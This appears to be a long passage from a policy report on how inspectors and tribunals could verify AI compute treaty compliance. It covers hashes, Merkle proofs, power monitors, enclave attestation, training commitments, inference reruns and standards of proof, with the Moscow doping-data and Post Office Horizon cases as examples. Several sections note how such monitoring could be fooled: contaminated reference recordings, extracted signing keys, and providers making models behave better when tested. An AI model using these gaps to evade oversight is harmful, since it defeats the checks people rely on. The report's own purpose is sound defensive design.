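A *hash* is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 32-byte hash from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover a file from its hash.

Company B can therefore give the monitors the hash of a log today and keep the log secret. If it hands over the log a year later, the monitors can recalculate the hash and see whether anyone has changed the log since. Cryptographers call the hash a *commitment*. If an outsider could guess the log's contents, the company adds a long random number before hashing, so that nobody can find the contents by trying every possibility.

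A *digital signature* shows who vouched for a record. The signer keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but making one requires the private key, so anyone who steals the private key can sign records in the signer's name.

To create a *trusted timestamp*, an independent service adds the time to a hash of the record and signs both. The timestamp proves that the record existed by that time, but not that the events in it happened at the times recorded.

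In an *append-only log*, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. The keeper could still rebuild the whole chain with false entries or show different versions to different people, so it has to regularly send the latest hash to outsiders who would notice a change. Browser makers have used public logs of this kind since 2013 to catch fraudulent website certificates.

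### Proving one entry in a million

Suppose Company B logs the work of the 10,000 chips that its customer rented. The log has 1,048,576 entries, and each covers two chip-hours. Together they cover just under nine days, the length of the alleged run on those chips. Company B wants to show the appeal body one entry without revealing the others, which describe other people's work.

A *Merkle tree* makes this possible. Company B hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, and hashes each pair. It repeats this with the new hashes until one is left, the root, which it sends to the monitors. To prove that entry 3 belongs to a log of four entries, Company B supplies entry 3, the hash of entry 4, and the combined hash of entries 1 and 2. The appeal body hashes entry 3, joins the result with the hash of entry 4, and hashes the pair. It then joins the combined hash of entries 1 and 2 with this new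 hash, in the order the log uses, and hashes once more. If the result equals the root, entry 3 was in the log when Company B committed to it.

Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. Since 1,048,576 is 2 multiplied by itself 20 times, the proof for one entry needs 20 hashes:

20 × 32 bytes = 640 bytes.

A list of every entry's hash would take more than 33 million bytes.

### Integrity, completeness and correctness

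A log has *integrity* if nobody has altered it, *completeness* if nobody left anything out, and *correctness* if its entries were true when written. The Merkle proof establishes only integrity. If Company B wrote "answering users' requests" while the chips were training a model, the proof would show only that the false entry had not changed since. If Company B never logged some of its chips, every proof would still verify.

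Nuclear inspectors also distinguish between the correctness and the completeness of a state's declaration. Baker and colleagues divide AI verification similarly. Inspectors must check that declared uses of chips are reported accurately and follow the rules. They must also check that there are no undeclared uses, in known or hidden data centres.

Inspectors can test whether an operator's records are correct by repeating some of the declared work. To test whether the records are complete, they need a separate measure of how much work the chips could have done, such as a count of the chips or a reading of their power use. Completeness is harder for an honest operator to prove, because the operator has to account for all of its chips' time to show that they did no undeclared work.

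### Chip registers and workload logs

The simplest AI record is a register of chips and their locations. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start now by counting the chips in each data centre and installing cameras to check that none leave. A later system could have chips report their own location by answering signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose answer arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending its signal must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The chip signs its answer with a private key, however, and a thief who extracted that key could send the answer from somewhere else.

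American politicians want location checks to stop smuggling. The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to set up security mechanisms for exported chips, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which has advanced the bill. The options include inspections, statements by companies, and location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The chip industry's association called the mandates "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that chip tracking was feasible, though the company put nothing in writing. In mid-November the bill was one of three senators were considering adding to the annual defence bill.

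A register shows where the chips are but not what they are doing. To answer an accusation of an illegal run, an operator can keep a workload log and argue that too few chip-hours are left unexplained for the run to have happened. At the speed assumed for Company B's chips, a run of 10^24 operations takes about 700,000 chip-hours. This is 0.4% of what all 20,000 chips provide in a year, so an annual log would need to be very accurate to rule out such a run. But it is a third of what the 10,000 rented chips provide in the nine disputed days, so an accusation with exact dates is much easier to disprove.

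Power readings can provide an independent check on a workload log. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip ran a small model with 168 million parameters. Kimpson trained software to recognize permitted work (answering requests or sitting idle) and flag anything else. When Kimpson hid 188 bursts of training among ordinary requests, the software detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 20,000 chips would produce more than 2,000 false alarms an hour.

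Kimpson's results also make Company B's explanation more plausible. When Kimpson left one kind of permitted work (the stage in which a model reads a user's prompt) out of the monitor's reference recording, the monitor flagged all of that work. An unusual burst of requests might set off an alarm for the same reason. A contaminated recording is worse, because the monitor can then miss real training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors can catch some of these faults by running a known training job and checking that the monitor flags it. The File should therefore contain the reference recording, the results of such tests, and the readings that led to the alarm.

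A power reading cannot show that the declared work took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) treats verifying that work as a separate problem, because a meter measures only the electricity the chips use, and the operator controls what they compute with it.

### Signed statements from secure hardware

Some chips can sign a statement about the software they are running, which engineers call *attestation*. The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip, from which the chip derives its private key, and publishes a certificate for the matching public key. When a protected area of the chip, called an *enclave*, starts up, the chip hashes each layer of software as it loads. An outsider sends the chip a fresh random number, which the chip signs along with the hashes so that nobody can reuse an old statement. The outsider then checks the signature and compares the hashes with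 those of the software it agreed to.

Attestation lets two parties who distrust each other run a test together. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) put a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and a private set of safety questions into an enclave on one Nvidia H100. Google could not see the questions, and the testers could not copy the model. The testers came from the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and used questions from the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a similar test with its own questions.

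The testers in the pilot still had to trust Google a good deal. Google made the model, ran the cloud service and signed the attestation report, and many of the paper's authors work there. AVERI also accepted that it could not inspect some of Google's code, because rewriting that code with public software would have taken too long. Even a perfect version would rely on the chip's manufacturer not to help the cloud provider cheat. If the United States were the accuser, State A could reasonably worry that the American government might order an American manufacturer to help forge a statement.

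Attestation can also produce a public record. In the prototype described in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), an enclave runs the audit and publishes a signed result that identifies the exact model, test code and questions by their hashes. A user can later check that the model answering their questions is the one that passed. The prototype ran a compressed Llama model with 8 billion parameters on Amazon's ordinary processors, because the enclaves it used did not support AI chips. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (the fragments of words that a model processes), 48 times the $0.12 cost on an AI chip. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the AI chip with similar processors without the enclave, which cost $2.61. Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves on AI chips could cut the overhead to about five times.

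These tests are still much smaller than a frontier training run, which uses thousands of chips at once. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judged that enclaves were better suited to checks on a single AI chip until manufacturers could protect a whole cluster. *Beyond Training* (2026) reported that, as of September, none of the four AI vendors it examined offered Nvidia's enclaves to customers who use their models over the internet.

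A more ambitious design would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks its work. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the case wipes the private key if somebody tries to open it, so the chip could no longer sign anything. An accident during maintenance would therefore look much like sabotage. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

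### Recording traffic without a trusted chip

Rival states might never agree on a chip that both trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that doesn't need one. A device at the edge of the data centre would hash everything that goes in or out and send only the hashes to the inspectors. The operator would keep the data. A passive splitter in the optical cable would give the operator a copy of whatever the inspectors receive, so the operator could check that no secrets were leaking. Each side would also timestamp the hashes as they arrived.

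The inspectors could later pick hashes at random and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random picks would find at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 96%.

The number of picks does not depend on the size of the data centre, so inspectors could check a huge one with the same effort as a small one.

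Nobody has built the device, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could make a demonstration version in a few months. It would record only what crosses the boundary, so it could not directly show what the chips computed inside. The operator might also have another way to send data out, so physical inspection is necessary. Some information could also leave inside a model's ordinary answers, which Cankaya and colleagues consider the largest gap.

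### Commitments to training data and checkpoints

A company that admits to training a model may have to prove how it did so, for instance that the run stayed below the limit or did not use forbidden data. It can save regular copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, and commit to them and to the training data as it goes, so that later changes can be detected. An inspector then picks a few stretches of the run, repeats the training steps from the saved checkpoint and compares the results.

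The company must commit to its records before it learns which stretches of the run the inspector will check. Otherwise it could prepare honest records for those stretches alone. *OVIG* (2026) uses a Merkle tree to prevent this, and Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, suggest choosing the stretches with a random number that does not exist until after the commitment. If the company invented a share *s* of the stretches, *k* random checks will catch it with probability at least 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. If it invented a tenth of the run, 44 checks give a 99% chance of catching it. But as *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) notes of a similar method, a committed record can still contain false work outside the sample. Sampling that is good at finding widespread fraud will therefore probably miss a single false step.

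Nguyen and colleagues tested the method, together with a statistical check, on models with up to 500,000 parameters. It caught most of the cheating but also rejected up to 4.4% of honest runs, depending on the type of model, so a compliance body could not treat a rejection as proof of a violation.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) tests a faster method on much larger models, with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. The software takes a compact fingerprint of the model at every update, adds it to a signed append-only log, and repeats 1% of the updates as a check. In the largest test, training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. An inspector with access to the training data can check whether the company used a particular text. The method caught almost every attempt to add, remove or swap enough data to change the model's behaviour.

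By a common rule of thumb, a run of 3 × 10^24 operations could train a model with about 160 billion parameters, some 80 times the size of the largest model Liu and Sharma tested. Their practical version also assumes that the company cannot tamper with a disguised program running on its own computers. That assumption is probably reasonable for the research leaderboard they built, but weak against a government.

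A *zero-knowledge proof* would avoid showing checkpoints to anyone, because it proves mathematically that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) uses such proofs to let a developer convince an auditor of a claim about a model without handing over the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that a particular model gave a particular answer, proofs that every training step followed the committed data, and proofs of a single property of the training, which take less computation. Zero-knowledge proofs usually take too much computation to be practical. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) estimates that they require more than 10,000 times as much as the original computation, and cites a small model for which proving one training step took about 15 minutes.

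None of these records would help Company B much, because it says it trained nothing and so has no training run to document. It has to show instead that the chips were used to answer requests.

### Repeating a model's answers

Until recently, inspectors had trouble checking such a claim, because the same model can give slightly different results when it repeats the same work. Chips round numbers as they add them, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. An operator could blame a mismatch on rounding, and an inspector could not easily tell whether that was true.

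*DiFR* (2025) tolerates these differences and looks for statistical signs of a false record. It repeats the operator's work with the same random starting number and compares the answers token by token. It could tell a model from a cheaper, compressed version of it almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of the differences are not random. When Cankaya repeated the work with the same software, settings, type of chip and number of requests processed together, the results matched to the last bit. The exception was some software for compressed models, which adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip, including the H100, on an ordinary processor, so an inspector could check the work without owning the same chips.

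The operator has little extra to record, just its set-up and the number of requests processed together at each step. The check then gives a pass or fail result, which suits an appeal body better than a statistical score. But the operator must record these details at the time, because it may not be able to reconstruct them after an accusation.

The main types of record compare as follows:

| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open | What it reveals | State in 2026 |
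|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | How many chips there are and where | What they are doing | Size and location of data centres | Inspections possible now; remote checks under debate |
| Workload log with outside sensors | What the operator declared at the time, and roughly whether the sensors agree | Whether the declared work really ran | Customers and volume of business | Power check tested on one chip; traffic recorder only designed |
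| Statement from secure hardware | Which software ran in the enclave | Anything outside the enclave | Hashes of the software | Pilots on single machines |
| Training commitment | That a declared run probably followed the stated steps | Undeclared runs | The sampled data and checkpoints | Tested up to 2 billion parameters |
| Sample rerun | That declared work gives the recorded result | What else the chips did | The sampled requests and the model, to whoever runs the check | Software tested; neutral clusters still to be built |

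### Rerunning Company B's work

In an ordinary appeal, the monitors' expert would say the power readings looked like training, and Company B's expert would say they looked like a burst of requests. The judges would have to decide which expert was more convincing. With good records, they could have the work repeated instead.

The appeal body would begin with the root of Company B's log, which the monitors received before anyone made an accusation. It would pick 20 entries at random, and for each one Company B would hand over the requests, the answers, the settings and the 640-byte proof. A neutral cluster would then repeat the work and compare the answers. Company B would need its customer's cooperation for this, since the customer chose the model and may hold the only copy.

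Twenty entries are enough because the alleged offence is so large. A run above the legal limit would have needed at least a third of the chip-hours in the log. If a third of the entries were false, the chance that all 20 picks would miss them is (2/3)^20, or about 1 in 3,300. The check would use 40 chip-hours and cost $80 at $2 an hour. If the monitors had alleged only that Company B trained a model at some point during the year, on any of its 20,000 chips, the appeal body would need to check about 1,200 entries for a 99% chance of finding a false one.

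Matching answers would show that Company B's entries are consistent, but not that these chips did the work in those nine days. Company B would also need traffic hashes recorded at the time to show that the requests arrived and the answers left at the logged times. The appeal body should also measure how long the work takes. If an entry lists two chip-hours but the work takes only one on the cluster, the other hour is unexplained. Chips that serve users often sit partly idle, so experts would still have to argue about how much idle time is normal. Power readings could help settle that, because an idle chip uses much less electricity than one that is training.

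The monitors should also commit to their raw readings, reference recording and software version, so that the appeal body can repeat the calculation that produced 3 × 10^24 operations. If they assumed the wrong type of chip, the new result would show it. The appeal body could also test Company B's explanation by sending the same burst of requests to the same chips and checking whether the alarm goes off again.

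The parties may still disagree about the result of a rerun. Arun and colleagues designed a procedure for a referee with very little computing power. Each side runs the same program and sends the referee hashes of its progress at regular points. The referee finds the first point at which the hashes differ, and both sides repeat only the stretch between that point and the one before it, with more frequent hashes. With 100 hashes in each round, three rounds are enough to find the first disputed step among a million. The referee then narrows the dispute to a single operation within that step and performs that operation itself. The procedure finds the right answer if at least one side is honest.

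Both sides must use software that forces every chip to add numbers in the same order. In tests, this software made a Llama model with about a billion parameters roughly 60% slower. Judges can use the procedure to find out what a program produces, but not which program Company B's chips were running in March.

The neutral cluster is the weakest part of the plan. It would handle private requests and perhaps a valuable model, so State A, Company B and the monitors would all have to believe nobody could steal them. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues list it among the things states have yet to build. An appeal body that needs only 40 chip-hours could use a few dozen chips in a guarded room, which should be easier to agree on than a large data centre.

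### Who should keep the records

If the monitors hold the only copy of their sensor readings, Company B cannot tell whether somebody has edited them. Company B can also destroy its own logs if nobody else has a copy. The appeal body's registry should therefore hold hashes of both sides' records, and each side should receive copies of the other's hashes. Neither side has a good reason to refuse, because hashes take up little space and reveal almost nothing.

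Deciding where to store the raw records is harder. Under the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the operator stores all the traffic for as long as the agreement requires. This keeps trade secrets and users' private conversations from the inspectors, but a hash is useless once the data behind it is gone. A fire at the data centre could leave an honest company unable to show what its hashes recorded. What a compliance body may conclude from a missing record is a question about the burden of proof, but a backup would often prevent the loss.

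A neutral custodian could store an encrypted backup. The key should be split among State A, the compliance body and the appeal body, with any two parts enough to open the backup, so that nobody could read it alone and State A could not block access by withholding its part. Keeping every conversation for years would still be a serious intrusion on users. A treaty could limit this by requiring operators to delete most of the raw data after a few months unless somebody had made an allegation, though a shorter period would give accusers less time to act.

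The registry also needs a history of the equipment, including who installed each sensor, when it was last calibrated and who replaced it. If a sensor is faulty, its measurements will be wrong even if the chain of hashes is intact. Cryptographic methods weaken with age, so the registry should timestamp old records again with newer methods.

### Tests that the provider may not log

Under Article 2(3) of the 2026 regulation, the European Commission can make a provider switch off logging during an evaluation, but only "to the extent necessary" to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality.

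The rule has a good purpose. A provider that could read the test questions might train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of roughly half of 31 models. A provider that knew when the Commission was testing could also make the model behave better during the test.

But the provider then has no record of its own if the Commission says the model gave dangerous answers. The regulation does not require the Commission to keep a log either, or to give the provider a hash of one. It does require a qualified electronic signature, the strongest kind in EU law, on documents the two exchange. A cover letter is therefore better protected against tampering than the test that might lead to a fine. If the Commission does keep a log, it might withhold it as an internal document.

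A sealed log would keep the test questions confidential while still letting the provider contest the results. The Commission would record every question, answer and setting, and give the provider a timestamped hash of the log the same day, which would reveal nothing about the questions. If the Commission later issued preliminary findings, it would open the log to the provider's outside experts, who could check it against the hash and repeat the test. An enclave like the one in Google's pilot could also show that the Commission had tested the right version of the model, at least for models small enough to fit in one.

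The regulation lets the Commission disable logging only as far as necessary, so a provider could argue that a sealed log makes it unnecessary to disable logging entirely. The Commission could also adopt sealed logs as its own practice without a change in the law.

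## Burden and standard of proof

Suppose Company B's log passes every test but covers only about seven of the nine disputed days, because a storage failure destroyed the records for the other two. The monitors still believe they saw a training run. Nobody can know for certain what the chips did on the missing days, but the compliance body still has to decide.

The *burden of proof* determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. If the monitors carry the burden and the evidence is inconclusive, Company B is cleared. The *standard of proof* is how probable a violation must be before the compliance body may find that one occurred.

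A treaty can shift the burden of proof without mentioning it. Under the Article 19 test in Iran's safeguards agreement, for example, unclear evidence counts against Iran. MIRI's draft treaty has a similar effect where it presumes a forbidden purpose and leaves the accused to show a harmless one.

### The standards in use

The lowest standard in common use is the *balance of probabilities*, which means more likely than not. British civil courts and the World Bank's Sanctions Board use it. Sports tribunals apply a higher standard to doping charges, *comfortable satisfaction*, which lies between the balance of probabilities and the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. The tribunal takes the seriousness of the charge into account. American courts require *clear and convincing* evidence before a state can confine someone to a psychiatric hospital indefinitely.

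The International Court of Justice requires near certainty when one state accuses another of a grave wrong. In Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia (2007), it required evidence that was "fully conclusive". In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the United States tried to justify its attacks on Iranian platforms partly by arguing that Iran had laid the mine that damaged an American warship. Other mines found nearby had serial numbers matching Iranian ones. The court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and rejected the argument.

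Courts rarely attach numbers to these standards. In a survey published in 1982, American federal judges on average put "more likely than not" at about 55%, "clear and convincing" at about 75%, and "beyond reasonable doubt" at about 90%.

An AI treaty should state the standard of proof it requires. The International Court of Justice didn't state its standard in *Oil Platforms*, and one of the judges, Rosalyn Higgins, criticised the court for this. Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute doesn't specify how sure the Board must be to find non-compliance. Each government on the Board can therefore apply its own standard, and perhaps a lower one to its enemies.

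### Why one alarm proves little

Suppose monitors carry out 10,000 routine checks of data centres, and 10 of the data centres are breaking the rules. The monitoring equipment detects 95% of real violations and raises a false alarm in 1% of the honest cases. The alarms then divide as follows:

real violations: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9

Only 9.5 of about 109 alarms, or 8.7%, are true. A compliance body that made a finding after every alarm would be wrong more than nine times out of ten, even though the equipment seems excellent. The mistake, which lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy, is to confuse the chance that an honest operator sets off the alarm (1%) with the chance that an operator who set it off is honest (91%).

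The share of alarms that are true depends heavily on how common violations are among the sites the monitors check. If they check only sites they already have good reason to suspect, and one in ten of those is breaking the rules, 91% of the alarms will be true. The compliance body therefore needs to know why the monitors were checking Company B, because an alarm during a routine sweep deserves much less weight than the same alarm after a credible tip.

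A second check helps a great deal. If the monitors test all 109 flagged sites again with an independent method of the same quality, about 9 of the real violators and 1 of the honest operators will fail:

9.025 ÷ (9.025 + 0.999) ≈ 90%.

The price is that one violator in ten now escapes, because both checks have to catch it.

This calculation works only if errors in the two checks have unrelated causes. Suppose a tenth of the false alarms come from a cause that affects both checks, such as an unusual kind of work that neither method recognises. About ten honest operators will then fail twice for that reason, and the share of true alarms falls from 90% to 45%. If the monitors run the same check twice and get the same errors, the second result adds no evidence.

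Shared causes of false alarms are likely in AI monitoring. Two power monitors like Kimpson's would raise the same false alarms if their reference recordings had the same gap. Scher and Thiergart also expect it to be hard to tell what chips are doing from their power use if a government is trying to mislead the monitors. They think temporary access to the operator's code could help by letting the monitors learn what the operator's normal work looks like.

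Of the six verification layers that Baker and colleagues describe as "largely independent", the two that use external devices, network taps and power sensors, would probably both rely on trusted computer clusters for their analysis. A bug in the shared software could make both produce false evidence against the same honest operator. A whistleblower's account corroborates a power reading better than a network tap does, provided the whistleblower isn't repeating what they heard about the reading.

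A treaty should therefore forbid findings based on a single alarm. It should also require the monitors to explain why their pieces of evidence could not all be wrong for the same reason.

### Matching the response to the evidence

An alarm with an 8.7% chance of being true is still worth following up. How sure the compliance body needs to be depends on the damage it would do if it were wrong. Let *C* be the harm from acting against an innocent party and *D* the harm from failing to act against a guilty one. Acting does less harm on average when the probability of a violation is greater than

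*C* ÷ (*C* + *D*).

If wrongly confiscating chips is three times as harmful as letting a violator keep them, the body should be at least 75% sure of a violation before confiscating them. If a needless request for information does a hundredth of the harm of ignoring a real violation, a 1% chance of a violation is enough to justify the request.

This formula can become dangerous when *D* is enormous. Somebody who believes that an illegal training run could lead to human extinction might conclude that a 1% chance justifies an airstrike. But *D* should include only the harm that a milder step would fail to prevent. If switching off the chips has already stopped the run, bombing them prevents little further harm and may kill people.

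Baker and colleagues suggest that the compliance body respond to ambiguous evidence in escalating steps. It would first ask for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts like those in arms control. If the answer is inadequate, it could investigate the suspicious site more closely, for example by sampling more of its work or interviewing more of its staff. The cost and disruption of a closer investigation also give operators a reason to keep good records.

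The next step is more intrusive verification. More people would get access to the operator's records, starting with its own relevant employees and possibly extending to inspectors who read its code. In extreme cases, the body could demand a pause while it investigates. A pause can be expensive, and it gives no assurance about chips the operator never declared.

In the example above, pausing every flagged site for two days would stop about 100 honest operators. If each had 20,000 chips, like Company B, and rented them out at $2 per chip per hour, they would lose about $190 million in total, or $20 million for every violator caught. Governments might think that worth paying to prevent a dangerous run, but a quick second check would spare nearly all the honest operators.

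Baker and colleagues' last option is a partial penalty, or a full penalty imposed with some probability. It is meant to deter a state from committing a series of violations that are each too ambiguous to prove. This danger is real, but a partial penalty is a poor way to address it. If the body imposed 8.7% of the normal fine after every alarm, around 100 of the 109 operators who paid would be innocent, and they would have no finding to appeal.

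The body could instead consider several ambiguous incidents together in one case. It would have to allow for the operator's size, because an honest company that undergoes 100 checks a year should expect one false alarm and has about an 8% chance of three or more.

A treaty could set the following standards:

| Step | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Request for clarification | Any unexplained alarm |
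| Focused inspection | An alarm that the operator's answer does not explain |
| Short pause | A second warning from an independent source, unless the run would finish first |
| Finding, with loss of chips | Clear and convincing evidence from at least two independent sources |
| Military action | Near-certainty, and no milder step that would work |

MIRI's draft requires "credible evidence" for a strike. A single alarm from good equipment might meet that standard, so the draft's most destructive response could have one of its lowest standards of proof.

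### The Moscow laboratory

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), a Swiss foundation, sets the rules against doping in sport. National bodies such as the Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA) agree to follow them. Investigators appointed by WADA reported in 2016 that the Moscow laboratory had been hiding positive tests. When a sample looked positive, a deputy sports minister decided whether to "save" the athlete.

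WADA declared RUSADA non-compliant in 2015. It reinstated RUSADA in September 2018 on condition that WADA received an authentic copy of the laboratory's data, and a WADA team copied the data in January 2019. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's award in *World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA)* (2020) describes what had happened to the data by then.

On 17 December 2018 somebody set the database server's clock back to 2015, deleted at least 450 backups, and filled the free disk space with zeros so that nobody could recover older files. In early January almost 20,000 files and folders disappeared from the laboratory's computers. On 8 January somebody replaced the database with an older version, and the false clock made it look as if that version had been there since May 2015. The same person then tried to restore the correct date but mixed up the day and the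 month, which set the clock to 1 August.

WADA's experts had an earlier copy of the database, which a whistleblower had supplied in 2017. RUSADA objected that nobody could verify this copy and that WADA had withheld some of the files in it. WADA had withheld them to protect a confidential witness.

The arbitrators avoided the problem by starting with the laboratory's own disks, from which the experts had recovered fragments of deleted records, including traces of messages between staff. One recovered record contained only the word "OK", but the database given to WADA had replaced it with a message about a bonus for manipulating results. Three altered messages also had identification numbers out of order. The arbitrators concluded from this evidence alone that somebody had changed the messages. Because the fragments matched the whistleblower's copy, they then trusted the copy enough to accept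 that somebody had also invented another 10 messages and deleted 25.

The whistleblower's copy and the fragments were nearly independent checks. The copy had left the laboratory more than a year before the changes, so the two were very unlikely to agree by accident. RUSADA's expert suggested that the whistleblower might have planted the fragments, but there was no evidence of that, and the expert said when asked that he had no other explanation.

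RUSADA accepted that the laboratory's system administrator had done the work the experts identified, but called it routine maintenance. Russian experts had said he deleted the backups to free up disk space, but the disk was 93% empty. A technical report that RUSADA submitted found no sign of the instability he said he was fixing. RUSADA said he missed the hearing because of pneumonia, but supplied no medical evidence. The arbitrators gave his written statement very little weight because WADA could not question him. They inferred that the work was meant to hide doping and to frame the laboratory's former director, who had exposed the scheme.

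WADA had to prove its case on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard than it must meet against an individual athlete. RUSADA argued for the stricter standard of Swiss law. The arbitrators held that the evidence met both standards.

WADA also did not have to prove what the lost files contained, or that RUSADA had touched them. A federal investigative agency controlled the laboratory at the time, but the rules made RUSADA responsible for delivering authentic data even if its government interfered. This was harsh on RUSADA, whose director publicly complained of betrayal, but the arbitrators thought the system would be ineffective if a national agency could escape responsibility by blaming its government.

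WADA asked for four years of restrictions on Russian participation in major events, and the arbitrators imposed two. They had no doubts about the facts and wrote that the deception "could hardly be more serious". They shortened the period because the usual penalties in WADA's rules were shorter and because WADA had meant to cover only one summer and one winter Olympics. They also weighed the combined effect of all the restrictions. They exempted the Youth Olympics because those athletes were unlikely to have taken part in the old scheme.

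WADA's president was disappointed, according to Cyclingnews' *CAS slams Russia doping scheme as 'cover up of cover-up'*. RUSADA (2021) rejected the findings about manipulation but announced it would not challenge the award.

### The Post Office's computer

In the Horizon scandal, the British Post Office accused subpostmasters using records that it controlled and that were wrong. The subpostmasters, self-employed shopkeepers, ran most of its branches and had to make good any losses they were responsible for. The Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system now run by Fujitsu, in 1999. Bugs in Horizon made money appear to be missing when none was. One bug could record the same cash transfer several times if the clerk kept pressing a key while the screen was frozen.

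The Post Office used Horizon's figures to accuse subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting, and brought many of the prosecutions itself. Courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015, according to the Law Gazette.

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer had been working properly before they could use its records. The Law Gazette recounts that the Post Office wanted the rule repealed, and that the Law Commission recommended this in 1997. After the repeal, courts went back to presuming that computers work correctly unless there is evidence that they don't. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums up the presumption as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise.

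The subpostmasters could hardly show that the Horizon accounting system was at fault, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error reports. The Post Office also told many of them that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more through legislation in 2024.

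The number of accusations should have been a warning. Hundreds of shopkeepers, most of them with clean records, were unlikely to have started stealing soon after they got a new computer system, and a fault in the system they shared was a much simpler explanation. But each court saw only one defendant and one set of accounts, so the pattern was easy to miss.

Reform has been slow. The ministry's call for evidence closed in April 2025. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69 (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026), and the law reform charity JUSTICE also argued for new conditions on computer evidence (*Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026). The presumption was still in force when the House of Lords returned to the subject on 10 March, and peers discussed a plan to change the rules of court procedure instead. Baroness Kidron called the plan a "quick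 fix" and asked how the victim of a glitch could argue their case "without having proper access to the system" (Parallel Parliament).

Her question also applies to section 69. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the shop's tills had been working properly. Under that approach, a Post Office employee who knew Horizon only as a user might have been able to vouch for it. Requiring prosecutors to vouch for their computer evidence does little to protect defendants who cannot test it.

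Older cases are still going through the courts. Before Horizon, some branches used Capture, a program supplied by the Post Office. Lord Beamish told the Lords that the Post Office at first said it had no information about Capture, but then opposed the first appeal against a Capture conviction. The convicted woman has died, and her elderly husband is waiting for the result. In June an influential group told the Post Office that the Capture convictions were clearly unsafe, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026).

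### When records are missing

An *adverse inference* is a conclusion that missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to produce it. It can be reasonable, since a company whose records clear it will usually hand them over. But records also disappear by accident. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* mentions a bug in the English courts' computer system that caused evidence to be lost or overwritten.

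Missing logs are stronger evidence of a violation when honest operators rarely lose theirs. Suppose a routine alarm has an 8.7% chance of indicating a real violation, and the operator's log for the period is missing. If half of violators destroy their logs but only 2% of honest operators lose theirs, the missing log raises the probability of a violation to about 70%. If 20% of honest operators lose theirs, the probability rises only to about 19%. The compliance body should therefore publish figures on how often logs fail across all data centres, so that tribunals don't have to guess the rate.

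Even the 70% figure falls short of clear and convincing evidence. An adverse inference should be able to support other evidence but never be enough for a finding by itself. It should also apply only if the party had a duty to keep the record and control over it. A gap in the record that the operator reported the same day deserves less suspicion than one it hid. Setting back the clock and deleting the command history, as in Moscow, deserves much more suspicion.

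The same rule should apply to the accuser. If the monitors lose their raw readings, the tribunal should assume the readings might have helped the accused.

A treaty can rely less on inferences by making failure to keep or deliver records a separate violation. That approach worked against RUSADA. The penalty should be smaller than the one for an illegal training run, or an honest company could lose its chips because of a disk failure. But if it is too small, a violator will choose to destroy the evidence and accept the penalty. One answer is a modest fine for negligence and a heavy penalty for deliberate destruction, with the compliance body required to prove that the destruction was deliberate.

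### Challenging the machine

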